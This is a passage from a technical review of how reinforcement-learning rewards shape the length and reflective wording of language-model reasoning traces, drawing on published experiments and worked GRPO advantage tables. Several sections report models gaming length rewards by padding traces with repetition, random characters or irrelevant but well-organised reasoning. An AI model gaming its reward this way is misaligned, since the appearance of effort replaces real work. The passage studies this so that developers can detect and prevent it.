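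These two runs differ in model size, number of samples and other settings, so we can't conclude from them that starting length made the difference. A third experiment in the same report is better evidence, because Chen and colleagues gave the same reinforcement learning to both of their fine-tuned 7B models. The model fine-tuned on synthetic traces started with short responses, which lengthened steadily as accuracy improved. Responses from the other model, fine-tuned mostly on DeepSeek-R1's traces, started long and then fluctuated or fell in length while accuracy improved. The two sets of traces also differed in quality, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of starting length either, but it does show that accuracy can improve without responses getting longer.

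Traces may even shrink to almost nothing. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about recordings of speech, sound and music. Their baseline was plain GRPO, with 90% of the reward for accuracy and 10% for format. After 400 steps, the baseline's accuracy rose from 65.2% to 75.2% on the MMAU benchmark and from 56.7% to 62.2% on MMAR.

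In the example Yu and colleagues publish, the baseline has to explain why a man in a recording says his last line. It writes a single sentence, which restates the wrong option it has chosen. They present their method, which adds written grading criteria and a length penalty, as a way to avoid the "degenerate collapse" of reasoning length. One sample answer is weak evidence about the average trace, but a collapse would be unsurprising on multiple-choice questions that depend largely on hearing the recording correctly, since writing more text between the required tags doesn't increase either reward.

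The short answers may have lowered accuracy somewhat. Yu and colleagues' full method scored 2.8 points higher than the baseline on MMAU and 3.6 higher on MMAR. But its criteria rewarded better reasoning as well as more of it, so the gain can't be attributed to length alone.

### Where "wait" comes from

The cause of reflective wording is similarly hard to identify. If a model writes "wait" more often after training, reinforcement learning might have introduced the word or amplified a pattern the model already had.

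Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They sampled answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and counted how often the word appeared per 1,000 tokens. They measured 120 released or final models, and intermediate checkpoints where developers had published them. OLMo-3, from the Allen Institute for AI, was the most useful lineage because its checkpoints cover pretraining, mid-training (a later stage on more selective data) and reinforcement learning.

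These are some of their measurements:

| Model | Training stage | Accuracy, before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL on a base model | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on a base model | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | RL on a base model | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
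| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | RL on a base model | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B RL-Zero | RL on a base model | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | RL after fine-tuning | 90.0% → 91.0% | 3.86 → 4.52 |

Reinforcement learning almost never introduced the word "wait". Kou and colleagues found 18 runs whose base model didn't use it. In 17 of them, the rate stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, even though accuracy across all 18 rose by a median of 42.9 points. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote "wait" four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens, though its accuracy gain is inflated because its base model does badly with the test's prompt template. In Kou and colleagues' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" didn't take the place of "wait" either.

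General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the exception. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in genuine self-corrections. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, since a late stage of Qwen3's pretraining used more reasoning data, but this plausible explanation is untested.

Training data, by contrast, usually introduced the word. Developers fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, starting from base models that didn't use it. Thirteen of the 14 began using it, and the median rate across the group was 3.54 per 1,000 tokens. In OLMo-3, the word appeared during mid-training, when the developers added thinking traces to the data. This evidence links the word's appearance to a training stage, but not to particular examples in that stage.

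Once a model uses the word, whether further training makes it more or less frequent depends on the recipe. OLMo-3's published recipe for reinforcement learning on the base model more than doubled the rate. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own GRPO recipe, which had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. After 400 steps, the rate was 0.81 times the base model's, compared with 1.58 times at the same step in the published run.

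They also deliberately trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write "wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct traces whose sentences began with "Wait,". The model then used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, "wait" did not appear once in a sample of more than three million tokens. Accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the average response had shrunk from 2,466 tokens to 767.

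Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the 3,072-token limit and received no reward, so GRPO might have removed "wait" by shortening the responses. Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and "wait" still almost disappeared from finished responses. They conclude that training penalised the word itself. But when they planted the neutral opener "Next," instead, GRPO removed 88% of its occurrences too. Much of the effect may therefore be the loss of a lightly learned writing habit and have little to do with reflection.

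### Reconciling this with reports of rising reflection

R1-Zero's surge in reflective words fits Kou and colleagues' account. Its base model already produced the word "wait", as did the OLMo-3 and MiMo base models, and reinforcement learning then made it much more frequent.

Chen and colleagues reported that reflective keywords became more common as they trained Qwen2.5-32B, yet Kou and colleagues found no occurrences of "wait" in 424,454 tokens from the same base model. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the word lists. Along with "wait", Chen and colleagues counted "however", "correct", "confirm" and "adjust", which are common in ordinary mathematical writing. In Kou and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "however" made up at least 99.6% of the sentence openers that matched their list of possible revision markers. Measured "reflection" can therefore rise when the keyword list is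 long, even if the model never writes "wait".

The prompt is another possible cause. Chen and colleagues recommend a detailed prompt with instructions to use phrases such as "Wait" and "double check". If they used it in this run, part of the increase may come from the model following those instructions.

None of these counts shows whether the model is checking anything. To test that, Kou and colleagues took partial solutions, made copies with one arithmetic error inserted, and had OLMo-3 continue both versions. They recorded how often "wait" appeared within two sentences:

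| Model | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After RL | 73.7% | 25.4% |

Contrary to the study's prediction, the word "wait" became more closely connected with errors as it became more common. This is the study's best evidence that reinforcement learning improved something like self-checking. But false alarms also increased. On one problem that both models solved, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times, in sentences such as "Wait, is that correct?" The trained model wrote it 36 times in a trace about 28% longer, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

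Using another language model to count actual revisions can give the wrong trend. In a small sample of 60 sentences, a panel of annotators found that the share containing a revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over OLMo-3's training. With one model as the judge, the share instead fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because that model counted far too many revisions in the base model's writing. A second model's counts roughly agreed with the panel's.

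Kou and colleagues conclude that a rising count of "wait" can't by itself show that a model has newly learned to reflect, and that anyone reporting an "aha moment" should state how often the base model already used the word. I expect this to matter more with recent models, because all four Qwen3.5 base models they tested already use the word between 0.93 and 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens. Their evidence on reinforcement learning comes from models of up to 32 billion parameters working on mathematics in English, and the results could differ at the scale of the leading labs.

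### Setting up the control run

The control should start from the same checkpoint as the run with the added reward and use the same questions, prompt, algorithm and sampling settings, because small differences in these can change response length by themselves. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, sampling 64 responses per question instead of 8 made responses longer, while a more detailed prompt made them shorter with similar accuracy. The control also needs the same averaging over tokens. If it used ordinary GRPO while the run with a length reward used Dr. GRPO, the comparison would mix the effect of the reward with the effect of Dr. GRPO's correction.

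Measurements of length and self-checking also depend on evaluation settings. The final OLMo-3 RL-Zero checkpoint wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6. At the lower temperature, 29.1% of its responses reached the length limit.

It helps to record length separately for right, wrong and unfinished responses. If only the wrong responses are getting longer, the length bias is a likely cause, and the developer can try the corrected algorithm before drawing conclusions about reasoning. Counts of reflective phrases should begin at step zero, with a separate count for each phrase, because in a combined total a change in the use of "however" could mask a change in the use of "wait".

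Ideally, the developer would also run the control with more than one random seed. Each published OLMo-3 series is a single training run, so the error bars on its rates reflect only the sampling of answers, not how much a second run with the same settings would differ. A developer needs to know how much runs vary before attributing a difference of a few hundred tokens to a length reward.

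## Rewarding longer reasoning

Developers had trouble with length before reasoning models existed, when they trained models on human preferences. In that method, they train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, applied this method to 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. They then trained a model with a formula that rewarded only length. Simulated annotators, language models standing in for people, preferred its answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, against 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. The learned reward therefore added little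 beyond rewarding length, though the comparison is weak evidence about quality because the simulated annotators may favour long answers too.

Some developers of reasoning models have deliberately rewarded longer reasoning. They do this partly because rewarding only the outcome can make reasoning shorter. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rewarding only the final label cut the model's explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Developers also hope that a longer trace gives the model room to try more approaches.

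### The STILL-3 length reward

Chen and colleagues had the second motive. Their length reward adds the response's length L, as a share of the maximum context length Lmax, to a score for correctness:

R = L/Lmax + 1 if the answer is right

R = L/Lmax − 1 if the answer is wrong

Right answers score between 1 and 2 and wrong ones between −1 and 0, so no wrong answer can outscore a right one.

They also tried to lengthen responses without changing the reward. In their measurements, right answers were much shorter than wrong ones, so they expected an outcome reward to teach the model to write less. They looked for training examples that would teach the opposite:

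- **Question selection** trains only on questions where the right answers are longer, on average, than the wrong ones.
- **Response selection** takes the longest right answer and the shortest wrong answer to a question, and trains on the two if the right one is longer.
- **Overlength masking** leaves out responses that hit the token limit, which would otherwise count as wrong.

Suppose a question has right answers of 3,000 and 5,000 tokens and wrong answers of 4,500 and 11,500. The wrong answers are twice as long on average, so question selection drops the question. Response selection keeps it and chooses the 5,000-token right answer and the 4,500-token wrong one for training, which favours longer responses. Both answers are labelled correctly, but the right answer is the longer one in this pair, even though right answers to the question are shorter on average.

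All of these methods made responses longer, the length reward most and masking least. As responses grew, fewer finished within the limit and accuracy fell. The exception was a reward for words such as "wait", covered in the section on self-verification phrases. Chen and colleagues describe the outcome as reward hacking and recommend letting length grow on its own.

An unfinished response has no final answer, so

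accuracy = completion rate × accuracy among finished responses

If the completion rate falls from 95% to 75% while the model still gets 60% of its finished responses right, overall accuracy drops from 57% to 45%, even though the finished reasoning is as good as before. Chen and colleagues plot overall accuracy and completion rate but not accuracy among finished responses, so their results don't show whether the reasoning itself got worse.

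The completion rate can also give an early warning, because it may fall while accuracy hardly changes. The longest traces are usually wrong, so the first responses to exceed the limit are mostly ones that would have failed anyway.

### Why a smaller coefficient doesn't help

Shrinking the length reward instead of removing it fails under GRPO on the questions where the reward does the most harm, as in the earlier example of a bonus for long traces.

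Take four wrong answers to one question, with Lmax at 16,000 tokens:

| Length | L/Lmax | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −1.34 |
| 8,000 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| 12,000 | 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.45 |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.34 |

An outcome reward would produce no update here. With the length reward, GRPO reinforces the longest failure more strongly than it would a correct answer in a half-correct group, where the advantage is +1. The longest response also reached the token limit, so it probably never gave an answer. Repeated updates like this would lower the completion rate, as happened in Chen and colleagues' experiment, though they may have used a different algorithm.

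Now multiply the length term by a coefficient λ and write x for L/Lmax. The rewards become −1 + λx. The −1 drops out when GRPO subtracts the group mean, and λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

A = λ(x − mean of x) / (λ × standard deviation of x) = (x − mean of x) / standard deviation of x

With λ at 0.01, the rewards are −0.9975, −0.995, −0.9925 and −0.99, which look almost identical, but the advantages are still −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) states the general rule that adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive constant leaves normalised advantages unchanged.

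Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, work through the same cancellation for a different auxiliary reward, including the small constant ε that implementations add to the denominator. The coefficient then survives only as ε/λ:

A = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x + ε/λ)

They use an ε of 0.000001, so a developer would have to cut λ to about 0.0000036 to halve the advantages in the table. Gwak and Ritter also warn that a reward can have a large effect on the update even if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the STILL-3 reward is an example.

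The coefficient λ does matter in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If the two shorter responses in the table were right, the full length reward would give advantages of 0.82, 1.15, −1.15 and −0.82. Cutting λ to 0.01 would bring them back to almost exactly 1 and −1. A developer who tests a smaller λ on mixed groups will therefore see the length reward's effect shrink as expected, and could miss that it doesn't shrink in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong.

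Groups with only wrong answers are common on hard questions. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, all eight samples will be wrong 66% of the time, compared with 17% at a 20% success rate. Length therefore has the most influence on the questions the model is least likely to solve. Switching to Dr. GRPO would let a small coefficient limit that influence again, as described earlier.

### The cosine reward

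Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, started from the opposite problem. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long traces from another model, then trained both with a reward for correctness alone. Traces grew until they reached the 16,000-token context window, and training accuracy at some point dropped to near zero. They wanted a reward that would keep length under control, and chose one that falls with length for right answers and rises with length for wrong ones:

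R = r_L + (r₀ − r_L) × (1 + cos(πL/Lmax)) / 2

Here r₀ is the reward at zero length and r_L is the value it approaches at the limit. For right answers, the reward falls from 2 to 1. For wrong answers, it rises from −10 to 0. Any response that reaches the limit gets −10. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the values are:

| Length | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 8,000 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
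| 12,000 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 16,000 (limit) | −10 | −10 |

The cosine reward was meant to encourage brief answers to questions the model can solve and more thinking on those it can't. On Llama-3.1-8B, it kept length and training accuracy much steadier than the plain reward did, and benchmark results improved.

With enough training, the model began lengthening its traces on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. They found that the pressure to lengthen traces was strongest when training accuracy was low.

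With these parameters, padding a response from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens without changing its chance of being right lowers the reward for a right answer by 0.71 and raises it for a wrong one by 7.07. Padding therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 10/11, or about 91%. The expected gain is 0.85 at 80% accuracy and 5.5 at 20%. The size of the gain matters because Yeo and colleagues used PPO, which compares a response's reward with a learned estimate of its expected reward and doesn't divide by the spread of rewards within a group of responses.

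Other parameter choices were worse. When Yeo and colleagues made the reward for correct answers rise from 0 to 10 with length, responses became drastically longer. Benchmark performance fell because fewer responses finished within the context window.

### Penalising repetition

Yeo and colleagues' remedy was a penalty on repeated N-grams, which are sequences of N consecutive tokens. Their algorithm scans each response for any run of 40 tokens that has already appeared in it and gives every token in the later copy a reward of −0.05. Repeating a 400-token paragraph therefore lowers the total reward by 20 points, twice the most a wrong answer could gain from being longer.

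The repetition penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than as a single deduction for the whole response. PPO's discount factor sets how far back a reward or penalty reaches. At 0.99, a token 500 positions before the repetition receives less than 1% of the penalty. MATH-500 accuracy was 55.7% without discounting the repetition penalty, 58.0% with a factor of 0.999 and 57.8% with 0.99. But also setting the factor for the correctness reward to 0.99 gave too little credit to early steps that led to the right answer, and accuracy fell to 47.9%, below the model's 50.4% before reinforcement learning.

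With the penalty, traces were shorter and benchmark results were better than with the cosine reward alone. The same failure occurs outside mathematics. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical reasoning model that repeated phrases to satisfy length-based rewards. The developers countered this with a penalty on repeated three-word sequences.

Turning such a penalty into a reward for variety is risky. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried rewarding the number of distinct ten-token sequences in a trace. The count shot up, then the model began writing random characters and irrelevant LaTeX symbols, and its accuracy fell sharply.

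### Gains that remain after the penalty

The cosine reward results don't clearly show that rewarding length helps. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the cosine reward and the repetition penalty raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 47.3% to 49.7%. The plain-reward run from the same starting point collapsed, so Yeo and colleagues give no score for it. The cosine reward did improve on that run, but the improvement may have come from the lower reward for long correct answers or the −10 for hitting the limit, both of which discourage length.

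Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of rewarding length. For each question, they set a target slightly above the starting model's response length, and deduct points from wrong answers in proportion to how far they fall short of it. Length doesn't affect the reward for right answers or for wrong answers that reach the target. They also penalise repeating ten-token sequences too often.

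They compared this with the same training on correctness alone, using the GRPO variant GSPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

| Starting model | Correctness alone | With length reward and repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.6% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.4% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 56.3% | 58.8% |

So gains can remain when repetition is penalised. On the 4B model, the length reward alone also improved accuracy, but it produced extremely long, heavily padded traces. The repetition penalty alone kept traces short. Using both gave the highest and steadiest accuracy of the three setups.

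One reason for caution is that the gain shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.5 as the models get larger, and none of the models is large by current standards. The length-rewarded models also write longer traces, so they use more compute than the models they are compared with. Wang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated training runs.

The gain from rewarding length also depends on the baseline. With ordinary GRPO on the 4B model, the length reward and penalty raised average accuracy from 43.6% to 46.9%, although accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 18.7% to 16.4%. Without a length reward, loosening GRPO's limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability increased the average to 49.9%. Adding the length reward and penalty to this stronger baseline raised the average by another 2.7 points.

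A second round of training, with the token limit raised to 12,000, increased the GSPO model's score from 53.8% to 56.3%. Wang and colleagues present this as continued scaling, but they show no control model that received the extra training without the length reward.

They argue theoretically that a model seldom discovers solutions that need long traces because it rarely samples such traces. Every token has some chance of ending the response. If that chance is always at least ε, the probability of a response of length L is at most (1 − ε)^(L−1), which shrinks exponentially with L. This bound is correct, but it is uninformative unless ε is fairly large. If ε is one in a million, the bound for a 16,000-token response is 98%, which doesn't show that long traces are rare.

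A better argument for rewarding length is that it might help with questions the model never solves. An outcome reward gives no update on these questions, but a push towards longer traces might lead to a first success, which the outcome reward can then reinforce. The objection is that this push doesn't favour good long traces over bad ones. Whether it helps depends on why the model fails. Longer traces should help if the model sometimes stops too early, but they may only add repairs that don't work if the problem is a bad opening. Restarting from matched openings, as described earlier, would help tell these cases apart.

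Part of the gain may also come from having any update at all on those questions. Gwak and Ritter suggest a control for this kind of explanation, though they didn't run it. To adapt it to length, the developer would compute the length rewards as usual and then shuffle them among the wrong answers in each group, so that the rewards kept the same spread but had no connection to length. If the shuffled run improved just as much, the gain would not be due to length.

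### Choosing gates, caps and token limits

A developer who still wants a length reward should first restrict it to wrong answers. Yeo and colleagues' failed setting shows the danger of rewarding right answers more when they are longer, and the restriction also stops GRPO from reinforcing length on questions the model always solves. The reward must also still include correctness. When *TRACE* (2026) rewarded argument structure and controlled length without rewarding correctness, the model wrote well-organised but irrelevant reasoning.

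The reward should also stop rising at a target well below the token limit. With a target of 9,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues' length term would give the four wrong answers from the earlier table these advantages under GRPO:

| Length | Advantage without a cap | Advantage with a cap at 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | −1.34 | −1.70 |
| 8,000 | −0.45 | +0.24 |
| 12,000 | +0.45 | +0.73 |
| 16,000 | +1.34 | +0.73 |

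With the length term capped at 9,000 tokens, the coefficient still cancels and the shortest response is discouraged even more strongly, but the response at the limit no longer beats the one at 12,000 tokens. Once all four responses pass 9,000 tokens, their length terms are equal and the update disappears. The cap therefore limits how far training can push length, which a smaller coefficient can't do. Unfinished responses also need to be penalized or excluded, because the cap alone still reinforces the one at the limit.

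Small increases in target length are safer than large ones. Wang and colleagues got stable growth in length and accuracy with targets 100 or 500 tokens above the starting length, but with a target 8,000 tokens above it, the model fell into repetition loops. The training limit was 8,192 tokens, so that target was at or beyond the limit for almost any question, and the reward effectively had no cap. Targets should also be based on the starting model's lengths, because targets based on the current model's average would keep rising as its traces grew.

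Keeping the policy close to its starting point may also help. Singhal and colleagues used a reward that depended only on length and peaked at a target length. Policies trained on it with a penalty on KL divergence won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on a dialogue dataset. Without the penalty, answers were longer and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

The repetition penalty needs tuning to the kind of text. Wang and colleagues found that checking for repeated six-token sequences flagged ordinary LaTeX formatting, while checking for fifteen-token sequences missed traces that repeated the same ideas in slightly different words. They chose to apply the penalty when a ten-token sequence occurred more than ten times. Thresholds of six and fifteen occurrences each lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points, which could be noise.

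The effect of a length reward also depends on which tokens it counts. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes a run without a length penalty in which final answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. A reward for the length of the whole response could therefore rise without any additional reasoning.

A higher token limit isn't always better. Yeo and colleagues trained with context windows of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on the same number of samples, and 8,000 gave the best results. They think models need more training to use a longer window. Chen and colleagues trained a 32B model without a length reward, starting with a limit of 8,000 tokens and gradually raising it to 20,000. They started low partly to cut off the long, meaningless text that base models often write early in training.

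If the completion rate falls below the control run's, the developer should stop raising the target and let a sample of the unfinished responses continue under a higher limit. If many of them reach right answers, the training limit is too low. If they mostly loop or finish with wrong answers, the length reward is producing padding, and a higher limit would only allow more of it.

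## Penalising long reasoning

Cost and accuracy both give developers a reason to penalise long traces. Arora and Zanette (2025) note in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* that long traces are slow and expensive to generate, and that even a large company could end up running a model that produces them at a loss. When they asked R1-Distill-Qwen-7B "How much is 1+1?", it wrote more than a page. Longer responses to the same question are also usually wrong more often, so a developer might hope that shorter traces will contain fewer errors.

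How to judge a length penalty depends on its purpose. If the aim is to save money, brevity is valuable in itself, and losing a point of accuracy to halve the bill may be a good trade. If the aim is accuracy, brevity is only a correlate, and the penalised model has to be more accurate than a control trained on correctness alone. Measuring the savings also requires this control, because an outcome reward can shorten traces by itself.

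### The main designs

Arora and Zanette penalise only right answers. Write c for correctness (1 or 0) and L for length. Their reward is

R = c × (1 − α × σ(z)), where z = (L − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of the correct answers to the same question, so a long trace doesn't lose reward just because the question is hard. The sigmoid function σ maps z to a value between 0 and 1, and α is below 1, so every correct answer still gets a higher reward than any wrong one.

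A simpler approach is a hard limit, which counts a right answer as wrong if it is longer than T tokens. L1, a 2025 method from Aggarwal and Welleck, puts a requested token budget in the prompt and penalises the difference between that budget and the response's length, which lets a user choose the length. A variant treats the budget as a maximum.

Other designs scale the penalty to the group of responses or to the difficulty of the question. The reward used to train Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 scored each response by where its length fell between the shortest and longest in its group. Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) multiplies the penalty by the share of correct answers to a question, so the penalty is larger on easy questions. GR³, introduced in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026), divides the reward by a factor that grows with a response's length relative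 to the group's average.

The table applies each design to the same group of four answers. Two are right, at 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, and two are wrong, at 6,000 and 10,000 tokens. The coefficients are illustrative, and all limits and budgets are 4,000 tokens.

| Design | Reward | Right, 2,000 | Right, 6,000 | Wrong, 6,000 | Wrong, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | c × (1 − ασ(z)) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
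| Hard limit | c if L ≤ T, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L1, λ = 0.0001 | c − λ × distance of L from T | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| Kimi k1.5 | c + 0.5 − (L − shortest)/(longest − shortest), with no bonus for wrong answers | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 |
| ALP, β = 0.00005 | c − βL × share right | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| GR³, α = 0.33 | c / (1 + αL/average L) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

L1, Kimi k1.5 and ALP also rank wrong answers by length. (ALP keeps a small minimum penalty even when no answer is right.) In a group with only wrong answers, GRPO would therefore reinforce the shorter ones, or with L1 the ones closest to the length budget. When Li and colleagues tried the Kimi k1.5 reward, training collapsed. They attribute this to the length term applying to wrong answers as well as right ones.

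The same restriction is possible without an answer key. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model that predicts what a shopper will search for next, a task with many acceptable answers. The model's reward compares lengths only among responses that pass a quality check. Compared with rewarding quality alone, the full reward cut the median trace length from 62 tokens to 14 and raised measured quality from 73.2% to 78.6%. The reward has several parts, so the gain in quality may not come from the shorter traces.

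### What a penalty on right answers achieves

Arora and Zanette trained the 1.5B and 7B distilled models for only 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics questions. On the 7B model, an α of 0.1 cut traces on MATH from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 1%. On AIME 2024, an α of 0.2 cut them from 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by 2%.

The penalty caused only part of that cut. Traces also got shorter in the control, where α was zero and the model was trained on correctness alone. On AIME, the model with α at 0.2 used only 22% fewer tokens than the control. If the 22% refers to the 7B model, the control used about 11,500 tokens, and training on correctness alone accounts for about half of the cut. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the penalty cut token use by 77% relative to the control, so it shortened answers to easy problems proportionally far more than answers to hard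 ones.

They also prove that maximising this reward preserves accuracy in an idealised setting, where the model can learn any distribution of responses and every question has a correct response. Such a model could memorise a short correct response to every question. The proof doesn't address the practical worry that a real model needs the long trace to find the answer.

Arora and Zanette deliberately left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When they put it back, length and accuracy both dropped sharply. This confirms experimentally that the coefficient cancels, as described in "Rewarding longer reasoning". When every answer is right, the division makes the push towards brevity equally strong at any α.

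### Two faults in a simple penalty

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse the simplest penalty on right answers:

r = 1 − γL for a right answer, and r = 0 for a wrong one

With γ at 0.00005, the two right answers in the group above get 0.9 and 0.7, and the wrong ones get 0. The group mean is 0.4, so before any division the advantages are +0.5, +0.3, −0.4 and −0.4. For a right answer, Peng and colleagues write this as

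A = (1 − p) − γ(L − p × M)

where p is the share of right answers and M is their average length. Here p is 0.5 and M is 4,000, so the formula compares each right answer with 2,000 tokens instead of 4,000. A right answer of exactly average length would lose 0.1 of advantage for being too long. If only one answer in eight were right, the comparison length would be an eighth of M. Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline, and argue that it over-penalises right answers.

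Rearranging the formula makes the fault look less serious:

A = (1 − p)(1 − γM) − γ(L − M)

The last term compares right answers with one another using the correct average, so the dilution doesn't distort that comparison. Dilution only shrinks the credit for being right and the penalty for being wrong, both by 20% in this group. GRPO's division then reverses most of this shrinkage. The four advantages become +1.23, +0.74, −0.98 and −0.98, and the two right answers average +0.98, almost the +1 they would get without a length penalty. Dilution should matter mainly in algorithms that skip the division.

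The other fault that Peng and colleagues identify is that a fixed γ would be too weak on easy questions and too harsh on hard ones. With the same γ, right answers of 400 and 600 tokens to an easy question differ in reward by only 0.01. On a hard question, a right answer of 12,000 tokens gets 0.4, and one of more than 20,000 gets a negative reward, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer.

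Their results for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B don't fit this account well. DDCA in the table is their own method:

| Benchmark | Correctness alone | Simple penalty | DDCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.1%, 1,921 tokens | 76.1%, 421 tokens | 85.0%, 1,211 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 86.1%, 4,166 tokens | 84.3%, 3,069 tokens | 86.2%, 3,248 tokens |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1%, 6,953 tokens | 74.5%, 5,336 tokens | 76.3%, 5,556 tokens |
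| AIME 2025 | 25.0%, 11,202 tokens | 23.3%, 10,160 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens |

The simple penalty did by far the most damage on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, where it should have been too weak to matter. GRPO's division is a likely cause, because when every answer to an easy question is right, it can make a saving of 200 tokens count as much as getting the answer right. (The control used an algorithm without the division, so part of the gap may reflect the change of algorithm.)

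DDCA addresses both faults. It gives each response separate advantages for correctness and length, computes the length part only among right answers, and multiplies it by the share of right answers. Most of the benefit on hard questions seems to come from the multiplication. Without it, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. When Peng and colleagues kept the multiplication but included wrong answers in the length comparison, AIME accuracy fell only to 25.4%, and MATH-500 traces grew from 3,248 tokens to 3,973. They take the longer traces as confirmation that dilution weakens the pressure to be brief, although in their theory dilution makes that pressure too strong.

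### Who pays for the compression

Hard limits cost accuracy on hard questions, and penalties scaled to the group can cost it on easy ones. Li and colleagues compared both kinds while developing GR³, after 800 steps of training on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 41.0%, 12,885 tokens | 87.2%, 5,788 tokens |
| Hard limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 tokens | 86.5%, 1,438 tokens |
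| Hard limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8%, 6,684 tokens | 87.6%, 2,918 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, α = 0.01 | 41.4%, 9,544 tokens | 76.0%, 1,349 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, α = 0.2 | 41.3%, 10,412 tokens | 60.5%, 1,265 tokens |
| GR³ | 44.0%, 8,760 tokens | 88.7%, 2,405 tokens |

The hard limits barely affected MATH-500 but lowered AIME scores by 6 to 8 points. Requested budgets have a similar effect. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a distilled 7B model with an L1-trained version whose traces averaged about 3,300 tokens. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.9% on MATH-500, and from 52.3% to 43.5% on AIME 2024.

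Arora and Zanette's penalty had the opposite effect, ruining performance on MATH-500 but not affecting it on AIME. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the trained model wrote a single incoherent line and answered −2i. The GR³ researchers attribute the failure to the penalty's division by the standard deviation of length. As a model becomes confident on an easy question, its correct answers converge on the same length, so the standard deviation shrinks and a few extra tokens count as a huge excess.

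That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The GR³ researchers say all their experiments use the standard GRPO advantage, which includes the division that Arora and Zanette warned against. Even with an α of 0.01, the MATH-500 score fell by 11 points, which is consistent with α cancelling out. The table is therefore better evidence against combining this penalty with GRPO than against the penalty itself.

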